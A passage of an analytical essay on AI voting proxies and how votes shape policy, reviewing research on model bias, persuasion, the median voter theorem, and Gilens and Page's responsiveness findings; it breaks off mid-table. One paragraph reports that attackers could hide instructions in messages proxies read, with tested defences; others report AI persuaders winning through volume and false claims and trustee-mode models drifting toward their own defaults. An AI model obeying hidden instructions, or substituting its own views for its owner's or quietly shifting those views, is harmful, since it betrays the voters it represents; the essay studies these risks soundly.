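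0.51 × 0.7 + 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.504.

The mistakes shrink the majority but almost never reverse it, because chance would typically move the total by only about 0.05 points.

But if all the proxies run on one model, they may all make the same mistake. A one-point bias against cheap buses would shift 10,000 votes and reduce support from 50.4 percent to 49.4, so the majority would lose. A human campaigner would have to persuade 10,000 people to have the same effect.

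Uneven accuracy can do the same damage without any bias for or against buses. Imagine that 49 percent of citizens want the cheaper fare and their proxies are right 75 percent of the time, while the other 51 percent oppose it and theirs are right only 70 percent of the time. The cheaper fare then gets

0.49 × 0.75 + 0.51 × 0.30 = 0.52

of the votes, and the minority wins. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters that the Brazilian models were worse at predicting conservatives.

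Gemini's advice also showed signs of bias in one direction. It agreed with a conventional matching formula for just under 70 percent of the German voters. But it recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two smaller parties. Atkinson and Saproza warn that the causes of such biases are extremely hard to trace.

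The bias may depend on what people ask a proxy to do. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as their constituents would, from trustees, who use their own judgement about what is best for them. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in both roles with a hundred invented American voters. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored how well off the person would be under each result. In one version, they did this for six successive five-year periods and calculated

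U = Σ αᵗ uₜ,

where uₜ is the score for period t, and an α close to 1 gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present. The trustee voted for whichever result had the higher U.

On issues that divide experts, models acting as trustees and giving most weight to the long term moved towards their default positions, the ones they took when they had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63 percent of the time as a delegate and 83 percent as a trustee. Averaged across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. On issues where experts largely agree, the same method moved votes towards the experts' view, and support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 to nearly 100 percent.

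The profiles were synthetic, so no real voter could confirm or reject these votes. Still, a trustee proxy seems much like rule by algorithm on a small scale. It might serve the voter well, but parliament would learn more about the model than about the voters if 92 percent of such proxies supported a policy.

To address the problem of a shared model, Hidalgo proposes an open marketplace where anyone can offer an algorithm and citizens choose among them. He wants proxies to work like email, which many organisations provide, rather than like Facebook, which one company controls. This would help if the algorithms made different mistakes. But the six models in the Brazilian test came from five developers, and all six were less accurate for conservatives and people without a degree. A hundred competing proxies could also be built on two or three underlying models. Competition would protect citizens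 better if independent auditors regularly compared the proxies' votes with those of a random sample of citizens who had studied the bills and voted on them.

An attacker might deliberately cause many proxies to make the same mistake. A proxy that negotiates has to read messages from other proxies, and someone could hide instructions in those messages. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on AI systems that draft statements of what a group agrees on, and found that the attacks' success depended on how evenly opinion was divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. He also tested defences, including software that detects the hidden instructions. Lavi adds that proxies would get much of their information from digital media, so anyone who could flood those media with falsehoods could mislead many proxies at once.

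### Whether citizens would keep forming views

A proxy might save its owner so much effort that she stopped thinking about politics. Schneier and Sanders consider this the most basic objection to their own idea. They write that political preferences develop through education, discussion and debate, rather than existing ready-made for an AI to find. A citizen who began to believe the proxy's account of her opinions could end up with no convictions of her own.

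Experience with other automated systems gives some reason for concern. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025), a literature review, describes research by Crootof, Kaminski and Price on how people who supervise machines often approve whatever the machine recommends and in time lose the skill needed to notice its mistakes.

Downs's argument also suggests that the passenger would have as little selfish reason to supervise her proxy as she now has to study transport policy. Spending three minutes checking each of its 200 votes would take her ten hours a year, and correcting one vote would almost never change a result.

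Hidalgo replies that proxies should expand people's attention and that having a say in more decisions might make them more curious about the laws under discussion. Another reply is that citizens have little to lose, because most have no opinion on most bills now. That is true of obscure bills, but if the passenger has never thought about parking charges, her proxy can't report her view on them and can only generate one that fits the rest of her profile. A proxy that abstained in such cases would represent her more accurately, but it would bring back some of the low participation that proxies were meant to fix.

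### Voting without public debate

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that people form their political views in families, movements, parties and associations, and change them over many years as they deal with other groups. It therefore questions the idea that preferences already exist and only need to be collected.

One of its examples is an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code*. Doctors and scientists dominated the discussion at first, but they later had to include patients and donors' families, who understood fairness differently. The groups took a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept. Proxies trained on everyone's opinions in the first year could have voted within minutes, but their votes would have reflected views that people later revised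 because of what they heard from one another.

According to the essay, lasting groups also give losers a reason to accept defeat, because the losers can expect to negotiate again and perhaps win. In Minnesota, a coalition of Islamic centres, churches, rural organisers and child-care providers helped to pass a large package of social laws in 2023, when their side had a one-seat majority in the state senate. Its members had distinct interests and stayed together by constantly negotiating over them. Proxies could have found a package that suited all these groups, as they did for the passengers and motorists, but it is much less clear that they could have built the loyalty that kept the coalition together when opponents tried to divide it.

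Supporters of proxies still want people to debate. Hidalgo imagines a university or newspaper running a "congress of avatars" and using its votes to start discussions. If 30 percent supported a bill, 25 percent opposed it and 45 percent abstained, he would expect people to rewrite the bill until it had enough support. Rymon describes proposals for "mass online deliberation", in which AI systems would translate, summarise and sort contributions so that hundreds of thousands of people could argue together. This seems a better answer to the essay than proxies that argue among themselves, because citizens would still hear one another's reasons. But it would require time and attention, which Hidalgo thinks people lack.

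### AI that changes the opinions it reports

A proxy that asks the passenger about the fare has to explain the bill, and the explanation may change her mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI systems can be. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with an AI system or a human persuader without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped to choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political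 topic. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and an AI system raised donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems were no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against them. The limit also cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, which persuaded them about as much as true ones did.

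Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The participants were also paid to give their attention, for a median of 14 minutes, to a stranger who was trying to persuade them, and few campaigns could get that much of a voter's time.

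An AI proxy could shift its owner's political views, since she would talk to it all year. It would have no instruction to persuade her, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that ordinary conversations with chatbots can shift political views too. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Designers could reduce the risk by keeping a proxy's explanations short, since the AI systems lost their advantage over trained debaters when they had to write like the debaters.

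Persuasive AI could also help citizens. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it might let a small charity or a group of local activists compete with richer opponents, and that people might end up better informed if its claims were accurate. A passengers' association without the money for canvassers could still pay for a chatbot. But even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could still favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

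By Ingham's standard, a company would control bus fares through the voters only if it could make them want any fare it chose. An effect of 1.9 points is far too small for that, and rival persuaders could counteract it. But it could still affect the result of a close vote, and the passenger's right to override her proxy would not protect her, because if the proxy had persuaded her to want a 3-euro fare, she would agree with its vote and let it stand.

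## How majority choice changes policy

An AI proxy that voted exactly as its owner wished wouldn't help her if votes didn't change what governments do. This is the first point on which the four positions disagree. Ingham thinks majorities control policy because governments would give them whatever they came to want, whereas Yudkowsky thinks voters can vote out a party but have little influence over what the next one does. If majorities have no effect on policy, the argument for indifference to AI government becomes much stronger, because groups would have as little to lose as individuals.

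### The voter in the middle

The *median voter theorem* is the best-known account of how votes turn into policy. The economist Duncan Black published it in 1948, and Downs later applied it to competition between parties.

Suppose five people must set an income tax rate by majority vote. They want rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, and each likes a rate less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. A rate of 30 percent beats any lower rate with the votes of the people who want 30, 40 and 50, and any higher rate with the votes of those who want 10, 20 and 30.

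Suppose two candidates who care only about winning compete for these five votes. If one promises 40 percent, the other can win by promising 35, and the first can retake the lead by promising 32. This goes on until both promise 30. The voters then have no real choice between the candidates, but whoever wins will set the rate that the middle voter wants.

If the voter at 20 now wants 45, the five favourites become 10, 30, 40, 45 and 50. The middle one is now 40, so the winning rate rises by 10 points. If instead the voter at 10 now wants 25, the favourites become 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50, and the winning rate stays at 30. The winning rate changes only when a voter crosses the middle, but the average favourite rises in both cases, to 35 in the first and 33 in the second. Someone who compared policy with average opinion would conclude in the second case that the government had ignored the public,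 even though it had followed majority rule.

The voter at 30 gets exactly what she wants, but by changing her mind she could move the rate only as low as 20 or as high as 40. The voter at 20 can't lower the rate even by demanding 0 percent, because the middle position would still be 30.

In a large electorate, this mechanism gives each voter a certain effect that is far too small to notice, whereas in the race between A and B she had a tiny chance of breaking a tie and having a large effect. Imagine that a million voters' favourite rates follow a normal curve centred on 30, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Near the middle, about 40,000 people want a rate within any one-point range. One voter who crosses the middle therefore moves the winning rate by about 1/40,000 of a point, and 10,000 who cross it move the rate by a quarter of a point. In practice governments change tax rates and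 bus fares in steps, so the single voter again has only a small chance of changing the outcome, by tipping the government from one step to the next.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Voters must disagree along a single line, everyone must vote, and candidates must care only about winning and keep their promises.

### When majorities go round in circles

Once voters disagree about more than one thing, there may be no middle. Suppose a council has money for one project and three voters rank the options like this:

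| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Cheap buses | New road | Tax cut |
| Motorist | New road | Tax cut | Cheap buses |
| Shopkeeper | Tax cut | Cheap buses | New road |

The passenger and the shopkeeper prefer cheap buses to the road. The passenger and the motorist prefer the road to the tax cut. But the motorist and the shopkeeper prefer the tax cut to cheap buses. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so none of them is what "the majority" wants.

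Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the result, even though the voters decide each vote. A chair who wants the road starts with the tax cut against cheap buses. The tax cut wins, and then loses to the road. A chair who wants cheap buses starts with the road against the tax cut, and one who wants the tax cut starts with buses against the road.

This can't happen in the tax example, because nobody ranks the middle of three rates last. Here every option is somebody's last choice. If three voters each ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible patterns, or about 6 percent, would produce a cycle. The figure rises to about 9 percent with a very large number of voters, and higher still with more options.

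### A party that wins with unpopular policies

Elections between parties can also go wrong because voters have to accept or reject a whole programme. The puzzle is named after Moisei Ostrogorski, a Russian writer who complained about this feature of party politics at the start of the twentieth century. In the table, each voter agrees with either party X or party Y on three issues, and votes for the party she agrees with more often.

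| Voter | Buses | Taxes | Schools | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | X, 3–2 |

Party X wins the election and then governs against the majority on buses, taxes and schools. Congruence is zero on all three issues, though nobody cheated and every vote counted equally.

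A rival party could beat such an unpopular government, but competition would not solve the problem for long. A party that copied X on everything except schools would beat X, because voters 1, 4 and 5 prefer Y's school policy. A party that also took Y's side on taxes would beat that one with votes from 2, 4 and 5, and a third that took Y's side on buses as well would win with votes from 3, 4 and 5. But this third programme is the same as Y's, which loses to X, so the parties have gone round in a circle, as the council did.

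Separate votes on each issue, such as referendums or votes by AI proxies, would give the majority its way on all three. They would also leave less room for compromise, since voters 1 to 3 all prefer X's programme as a whole to Y's.

### Whether there is a popular will

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), William Riker argued from such cases that there is no popular will for governments to carry out. Reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same opinions. When a cycle exists, the result depends on who controls the agenda or who votes insincerely. Outsiders usually see only the result, so they can't tell whether it reflects what people wanted or how somebody arranged the vote. Riker thought elections still had one use, to let voters remove officials they dislike.

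He illustrated the argument with the decades before the American Civil War. In his account, politicians who kept losing on economic questions raised the issue of slavery to split the majority that was beating them.

Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) by re-examining the historical cases, including Riker's, and arguing that nearly every published example of a cycle in real politics is mistaken. Real voters' opinions are much more alike than random rankings are, because people share information, interests and parties. When opinions are this similar, cycles are rare and most sensible voting rules choose the same winner.

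Mackie's case that cycles are rare seems stronger than Riker's case that they are common. Nobody in the nineteenth century recorded how voters ranked the options they didn't choose, so Riker had to reconstruct those rankings, and a modest change in the reconstruction can remove a cycle. But even if cycles are rare, the voters in the five-person election still lost on every issue. Riker's view also doesn't imply that citizens lack control, since he thought they could still vote their rulers out.

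### Replacing politicians or making them adapt

A majority that wants lower bus fares can get them in two ways. It can replace the transport minister with someone who already supports lower fares, or the minister can cut fares to avoid being replaced. To learn which matters more, researchers have to distinguish what politicians do out of conviction from what they do for fear of being voted out.

In *Do Voters Affect Or Elect Policies?*, Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) found a way to do this for the American House of Representatives, using very close races. Luck largely decides which party wins a district by a few hundred votes. Districts that Democrats barely won should therefore resemble, on average, those they barely lost, with residents who want much the same things. If the median voter theorem described these races exactly, it wouldn't matter who won, because both candidates would have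 promised what the middle voter in the district wanted.

Researchers can also use close races to test whether politicians adapt. A party that barely wins a seat usually does better there in the next election, because its candidate now has the advantages of holding office. The win makes the party stronger there without any change in what residents want.

To see how the test works, take some invented numbers. Democrats from these districts score 80 on a scale of liberal voting from 0 to 100, and Republicans score 30. A narrow Democratic win raises the chance that a Democrat will hold the seat after the next election from 25 to 75 percent. If neither party changes its positions, the expected score after that election is higher by

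(0.75 − 0.25) × (80 − 30) = 25 points

in districts the Democrats barely won. If the Democrats' greater strength also pulled the Republican candidate to the left and left the Democrat freer to vote as she liked, the difference would be more than 25.

Lee and colleagues found no such extra effect. A large increase in the Democrats' strength did not move both parties' candidates to the left, and a legislator's electoral strength had no effect on how he voted. They concluded that voters "merely elect policies." Their explanation is that candidates can't credibly promise to compromise, because voters expect them to follow their own convictions once in office. In *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"*, Button (2018) repeated the analysis with newer statistical methods and elections up to 2012, and got the same results.

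This would make the bus passenger's control quite crude. She and her allies could choose between two ministers with fixed opinions, but they couldn't push either of them towards a fare in between.

In *How Do Voters Matter?*, however, Jones and Walsh found that the make-up of a district directly affects how individual representatives vote, as well as which party wins the seat. American states redraw their congressional districts after each census, which adds Democrats to some and takes them from others. After the changes of the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, representatives of districts that gained Democrats voted further to the left, only partly because those districts were more likely to elect a Democrat.

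The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. A narrow win changes how safe a party is but not what its voters want, whereas redrawing a district changes who the voters are. A representative might well ignore a weaker opponent and still take notice of 20,000 new constituents who disagree with her.

State laws over a longer period also suggest that politicians adapt to public opinion. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw, 2018) used data from 1936 to 2014 to compare how liberal each American state's public was with how liberal its policies later became. More liberal publics got more liberal policies on economic matters and, especially, on social ones. Party control accounted for only a fraction of this link. If voters influenced policy only by changing the party in power, there would be no such link among states governed by the same party.

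The rest presumably came mostly from politicians who changed their positions while in office. Some may have come from voters replacing a politician with a different sort of politician from the same party, which a measure of party control would miss. Because Caughey and Warshaw looked at later changes in policy, politicians leading opinion is a less likely explanation for their result than it would be for a comparison at a single date. They can't rule out that something else changed both opinion and policy, such as a national campaign that won over the public first and legislators afterwards.

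Policy responds slowly to public opinion, and large changes were the sum of small ones over many years. As a hypothetical example, if a state closed 5 percent of the remaining gap between its policy and what its public wanted each year, it would take between 13 and 14 years to close half. At that pace, a public could have real influence over policy while many of its members waited decades to see the result. Statewide averages also don't show whose opinions count most, which may differ with income.

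### Opinion that pushes back

Policy affects opinion as well. In *Degrees of Democracy*, the political scientists Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien compare the public to a thermostat. When a government does more of something, people's wish for still more of it falls, and when it does less, the wish grows. In its simplest form,

R = P* − P,

where P* is the amount of a policy that the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is how much more it asks for.

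Say the public wants the state to spend 100 million euros a year on buses and the state spends 80 million. R, the difference, is 20 million, so most people tell pollsters they want more spending. A new government raises spending to 110 million. R is now minus 10 million, and most people say they want less. The public still wants the state to spend 100 million, although the polls make it look as if people have turned against buses.

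Soroka and Wlezien discuss how people manage this in *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?*, an interview on the website of the Niskanen Center, a think tank. They find that television and newspaper coverage is a good signal of where national policy is heading, and that the public as a whole reacts to it, not just the best-informed people. This makes Downs's argument that voters have no reason to learn about policy somewhat less worrying. A passenger who couldn't name the transport minister might still know from the news that bus spending had gone up a lot.

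One result is that voters tend to think each party goes too far. This frustrates politicians, because support for a government's programme can fall when the government does what it promised. But *Degrees of Democracy* argues that if opinion didn't move in this way, even politicians who wanted to follow it would learn little from it. They would hear the same demand for more buses whether they had doubled the number of buses or halved it.

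The model also explains how policy can follow opinion over several years, as Caughey and Warshaw found, even though opinion moves the other way in the year after a big policy change. A heating system behaves similarly. The furnace runs when the room is cold, and demand for heat falls once the room is warm.

Soroka and Wlezien study whether the public in the United States, Britain and Canada reacts to spending, and whether budgets then react to the public. Only the second question bears directly on control, because people living under a dictator can also notice that he has cut bus services and want more of them.

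### What happened when new groups could vote

Studies of opinion always leave some doubt about what caused what, so a change in who can vote gives a cleaner test. In the earlier example, five voters want tax rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. If two more people, who want 45 and 60 percent, are allowed to vote, the middle preference rises from 30 to 40 percent. The winning rate rises with it, although nobody has changed their mind. Policy should therefore move towards what the new voters want, whatever led those in power to extend the vote.

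American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, the economist Grant Miller used these dates to look for a sudden break in each state's trends when its law changed. He starts from evidence that women give more weight to children's welfare than men do when they make choices. At the time, scientists had recently shown that bacteria cause many diseases, but parents still needed to learn how to protect their children.

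Legislators began to vote differently as soon as women could vote, and local spending on public health rose suddenly. The money paid for large door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year across the country.

Miller found that changes came immediately after women gained the vote. A general rise in support for reform is therefore less likely to explain both women's suffrage and public health programmes, because reform movements usually grow gradually and the states adopted suffrage decades apart. The speed also suggests that legislators already in office adapted, since women hadn't had time to replace many of them.

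Black citizens in the American South had a legal right to vote long before most of them could use it. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the literacy tests that seven of the eleven southern states used to keep them off the electoral register. *Valuing the Vote* (2012), a summary by the research institute NBER of a paper of the same name, reports that Black registration in Mississippi was below 8 percent just before the act. By 1967, Black registration was above 50 percent in every southern state.

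*Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) examines whether state aid shifted toward counties with more new voters. Simply comparing aid before and after 1965 would mix up the effect of the Voting Rights Act with everything else that changed in those years, so the published version makes three comparisons at once over a 20-year period.

An example with invented figures shows how the comparison works. In the states that lost their literacy tests, aid rises by 30 percent in counties with many Black residents and by 20 percent in counties with few, a difference of 10 points. In southern states that never had the tests, the increases are 22 and 20 percent, a difference of 2 points. Subtracting 2 from 10 leaves 8 points. This removes the effect of anything that raised aid everywhere or favoured Black communities in both groups of states.

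After these comparisons, turnout and state aid still rose more in counties with larger Black populations in the former literacy-test states. Cascio and Washington estimated that aid grew roughly in proportion to turnout, so a county whose turnout in presidential elections rose by 10 percent got about 10 percent more from the state. These comparisons would not account for a programme that favoured Black communities only in the states that had used the tests. Still, state politicians had a clear motive to send money where the new voters lived, and it is hard to think of another motive that would produce this pattern.

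In Brazil, electronic voting machines in effect enfranchised many citizens, most of them with little education, without changing their legal rights. Voters who had trouble reading and writing often spoiled paper ballots by mistake, so officials did not count their votes. The machines reduced these errors. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, first compared municipalities just above and just below the size at which they got the machines. These places were otherwise alike, but those with machines had fewer uncounted votes.

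Because the machines reached states at different rates, he could then compare how the states' budgets changed. As the machines spread, state governments shifted spending towards health care, which particularly helps poor people. Use of health services went up and infants' health improved.

The machines also changed how people could cheat, which makes the cause less certain. *Free or fair elections?*, another study of their introduction, explains that they made it harder for officials to add votes during the count, as had happened with paper ballots, but more attractive for individuals to vote illegally more than once. Politicians may therefore have responded partly to the change in fraud. That would weaken Fujiwara's study more as evidence about poor voters in particular than as evidence that politicians respond to whichever votes get counted.

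When millions of women, Black southerners and Brazilians with little schooling gained an effective vote, governments changed what they spent money on, and some children survived who would otherwise have died. This happened even though each of them had no more than a tiny chance of deciding an election.

### Whether voters punish governments for bad luck

In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters engage in "blind retrospection", punishing governments for hard times without working out whether the government had anything to do with them.

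The claim threatens both routes from votes to policy. Replacement becomes less reliable as luck has more effect on how well off voters feel. Suppose a government leaves each voter 200 euros a year better off than its rivals would, and people re-elect it whenever they feel better off than the rivals would have left them. If luck adds or subtracts a random amount with a standard deviation of 200 euros, the government wins re-election 84 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 1,000 euros, it wins only 58 percent of the time.

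Droughts, recessions and other misfortunes can also weaken adaptation by making the vote less predictable. When the vote had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the 10,000 voters who deserted candidate A over bus fares cut her chance of winning by 19 points. If misfortunes widened the standard deviation to 5 points, losing those voters would cut her chance by only 8 points, from 58 to 50 percent, so a minister would have less than half as much reason to worry about them.

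The book's most famous example comes from the summer of 1916, when sharks killed four people in or near New Jersey's coastal waters. When President Woodrow Wilson ran for re-election that November, his share of the vote was about 3 percentage points lower in the four Jersey Shore counties than in the rest of the state, after accounting for his 1912 results. In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) explain that they chose this case because the attacks left resorts with 75 percent of their rooms empty in high season, and because people explicitly blamed Wilson for failing to solve the problem, even though a president can't control sharks.

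*Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (Fowler and Hall, 2017) examined all 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, an attack reduced the vote share of the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

Fowler and Hall also reanalysed the New Jersey data. They tried 396 combinations of the choices a researcher has to make, such as which counties count as affected and whether to leave any out. In 91 percent of them Wilson's estimated loss was smaller than in the book, and in 74 percent it was not statistically significant. The book had also compared towns within Ocean County and found a drop of 12.8 points in beach towns. The drop shrank to 5.6 points when Fowler and Hall put back one town, which they thought Achen and Bartels had left out by mistake. Across 67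 towns in all four counties, beach towns moved towards Wilson by 0.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Their most telling test compared coastal and inland counties in 593 state results from presidential elections where no fatal shark attack had happened recently. In 32 percent of these, the gap was at least as large as New Jersey's in 1916, and in 27 percent it was statistically significant. A sound test would produce a significant result by chance only about 5 percent of the time. Coastal counties share an economy and often a political history, so their votes tend to shift together for reasons unrelated to sharks.

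Achen and Bartels answered every point. They said they had never claimed that shark attacks in general sway elections, only that attacks can do so when they cause economic losses and people blame the president, which is rare. They defended their choice of counties on historical grounds. For instance, they had left out Essex County because its Democratic boss had worked against Wilson in 1912, which made that year's result there a poor baseline. They also said that Fowler and Hall had misunderstood how Ocean County ran elections at the time, and that correcting the data restored the effect in the beach towns. They argued that differences in elections without sharks, such as the familiar one between New York City and upstate New York, show that many things influence elections, not that the sharks made no difference in 1916.

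They are right that a shark attack nobody blamed on the president can't test their theory. But the comparison with elections without shark attacks weakens their case more than they acknowledge. If coastal counties often drift a few points from inland ones, a drift of 3 points in 1916 is weak evidence for any particular cause. Knowing New Jersey's history helps in choosing a baseline, but it doesn't show what else was on the minds of voters at the Shore that autumn.

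Besides shark attacks, Achen and Bartels studied droughts and unusually wet periods across the twentieth century, and found that voters punished the party in power for them most of the time. In *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior*, Graham and colleagues tested this finding, along with other researchers' claims that tornadoes and college football results affect elections. Each of the three studies held up well in some respects and badly in others. Graham and colleagues add that if they had wanted to discredit any one of the studies, they could have found a way of analysing the data that did so.

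Critics think this is too generous, and one response is titled *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*. In *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?* (2023), Graham and colleagues agree that the evidence is weaker than earlier research suggested, but think the critics exaggerate how weak. Voters probably do blame governments for bad weather sometimes, but this seems unlikely to outweigh everything else, since the studies of new voters show politicians acting as if their policies affected election results.

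Even if governments do lose votes after disasters, that wouldn't prove that voters are unreasonable. Ashworth and colleagues argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that events outside a government's control change what voters can learn about it. A storm, for example, shows whether a minister had the drains cleared and the emergency buses ready. Suppose most voters thought her slightly better than her opponent and would have re-elected her without a storm. If the storm shows that she was well prepared, they will still vote for her, but if it shows that she wasn't, many will switch to her opponent. Ministers like her will therefore lose votes on average after storms, even if every voter has drawn a sensible conclusion.

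## Whether policy follows most citizens or the affluent

Policy can follow average opinion even if politicians listen to only some of the public. When rich and poor people want the same bus fare, a minister who cares only about the rich will seem to respond to everybody. To find out whose views influence policy, researchers need cases where the groups want different things.

The political scientist Martin Gilens looked for such cases on a larger scale than anyone before him, and concluded in 2005 that when the views of poorer and richer Americans differ, government policy is "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens." If he is right, a majority gets its way mainly when richer people agree with it, and most citizens would have little collective control to lose to an AI government. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a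 Generation* (2026), the political scientist Peter Enns counts more than 8,250 academic works that cite this research, and argues that its best-known result comes from how Gilens selected his data.

### How Gilens and Page compared the groups

Gilens collected survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy, such as a fence along the whole Mexican border. This gave him 1,779 proposals. For each one, he estimated the share in favour at the 10th percentile of income (the poor), the 50th (the middle) and the 90th (the affluent). He then checked whether the change happened within four years.

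Each group's support, taken separately, predicted which proposals became policy. But that would be true even if only the affluent had influence, because the groups usually agree. Across the proposals, the views of the affluent had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the poor and 0.94 with those of the middle-income group, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together.

In his book *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens therefore kept only the proposals on which two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the poor and the affluent, this left 723. He then fitted, for each group,

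ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(S / (1 − S)),

where S is the share of the group in favour, P is the chance that the proposal becomes policy, and β measures responsiveness to that group. He found a β of 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. By these estimates, when support among the affluent rises from 20 to 80 percent, the chance of adoption rises from about 20 to 47 percent. The same rise among the poor takes it from 34 to 35 percent.

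In 2014, Gilens and Benjamin Page put the middle, the affluent and organised interest groups into one model, to estimate the effect of each while holding the others constant. They recorded where 43 powerful organisations stood on each proposal and combined their positions as

A = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1),

where F is the number in favour and O the number opposed, and a group with only a mild view counts as half. Because of the logarithm, the first group to support a proposal adds 0.69 to its score and the eleventh adds only 0.09.

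Gilens and Page estimated a coefficient of 0.76 for the influence of affluent citizens on policy, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for middle-income citizens. With the other influences held constant, a proposal had roughly a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or most middle-income citizens wanted it. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Business groups together had nearly twice the effect of mass organisations such as unions, mostly because more of them took a position on each proposal. An individual business group had about as much influence as an individual mass organisation.

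Gilens and Page argue that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but only because the affluent want them too. That would make citizens lucky in Brian Barry's sense, like a bus passenger who wants low fares when the minister already favours them.

### Democracy by coincidence

Omar Bashir, an early critic, counted how often each group got its way when most people in the middle and most of the affluent were on opposite sides. *Reconsidering the Middle* (Enns, 2015) reports that the middle got its way in 47 percent of these 185 cases and the affluent in 53 percent. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed Gilens's data in 2017 and also found a nearly even split, according to the notes to a Strength In Numbers podcast with Enns.

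Contrary to some press coverage, this count shows that the affluent did not win nearly every dispute. But it is weak evidence that policymakers listened to the middle. When the groups disagreed, the middle was more often the side that opposed change, and American institutions make any change difficult. Even proposals that 80 percent of the public supported became policy only about 43 percent of the time. Many of the disputes the middle won, 47 percent of the total, may therefore have gone its way because policy is hard to change.

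Bashir also questioned the statistics. He generated artificial data in which the middle had a substantial coefficient of 0.41, but the 2014 method estimated it as close to zero in more than a fifth of his trials. Gilens replied that Bashir had discarded about 95 percent of the data sets he generated, and that those he kept had unusually weak links between average opinion and policy. When Gilens kept them all and removed another step that had shrunk the coefficients, fewer than 1 percent of trials gave a result near zero. His reply seems to refute the criticism based on this simulation, but it doesn't affect the count of 185 disagreements.

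In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns asked why middle-income people don't vote out politicians who ignore them, and suggested that policy usually matches their preferences anyway. Two groups can support proposals to different degrees and still rank them in the same order. Suppose 60 percent of the affluent and 45 percent of middle-income people want cheaper buses, while 40 percent of the affluent and 25 percent of middle-income people want a new road. A government that starts with the most popular proposal will start with buses, whichever group it listens to. But a government that adopted only what most middle-income people wanted would adopt neither, so a shared ranking doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

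Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, answered that he had always distinguished a group's influence from how often policy matches its wishes. He also denied that policy matched middle-class wishes often enough to satisfy people, and pointed out that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle class to get the changes they strongly favoured. Enns replied that this comparison used only 5.1 percent of the proposals. If the middle class had done as well as the affluent on these, about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have been different.

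Twenty is a small share of the total, though some of the twenty could matter a lot to the people affected. The objection about luck remains even if the rate of agreement is high, because the affluent could change their minds.

### How Simpson's paradox can hide responsiveness

Enns's 2026 paper goes further and challenges the evidence that middle-income and poor citizens lack influence. His argument rests on *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within each part of a data set disappears or reverses in the combined data.

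The invented figures below show how this can happen. They describe 400 proposals, 100 of each kind, on which the poor and the affluent differ by 15 points.

| Who is keener on the proposal | Poor in favour | Affluent in favour | Adopted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 45% | 40 |
| The affluent | 50% | 65% | 50 |
| The poor | 50% | 35% | 30 |
| The poor | 70% | 55% | 40 |

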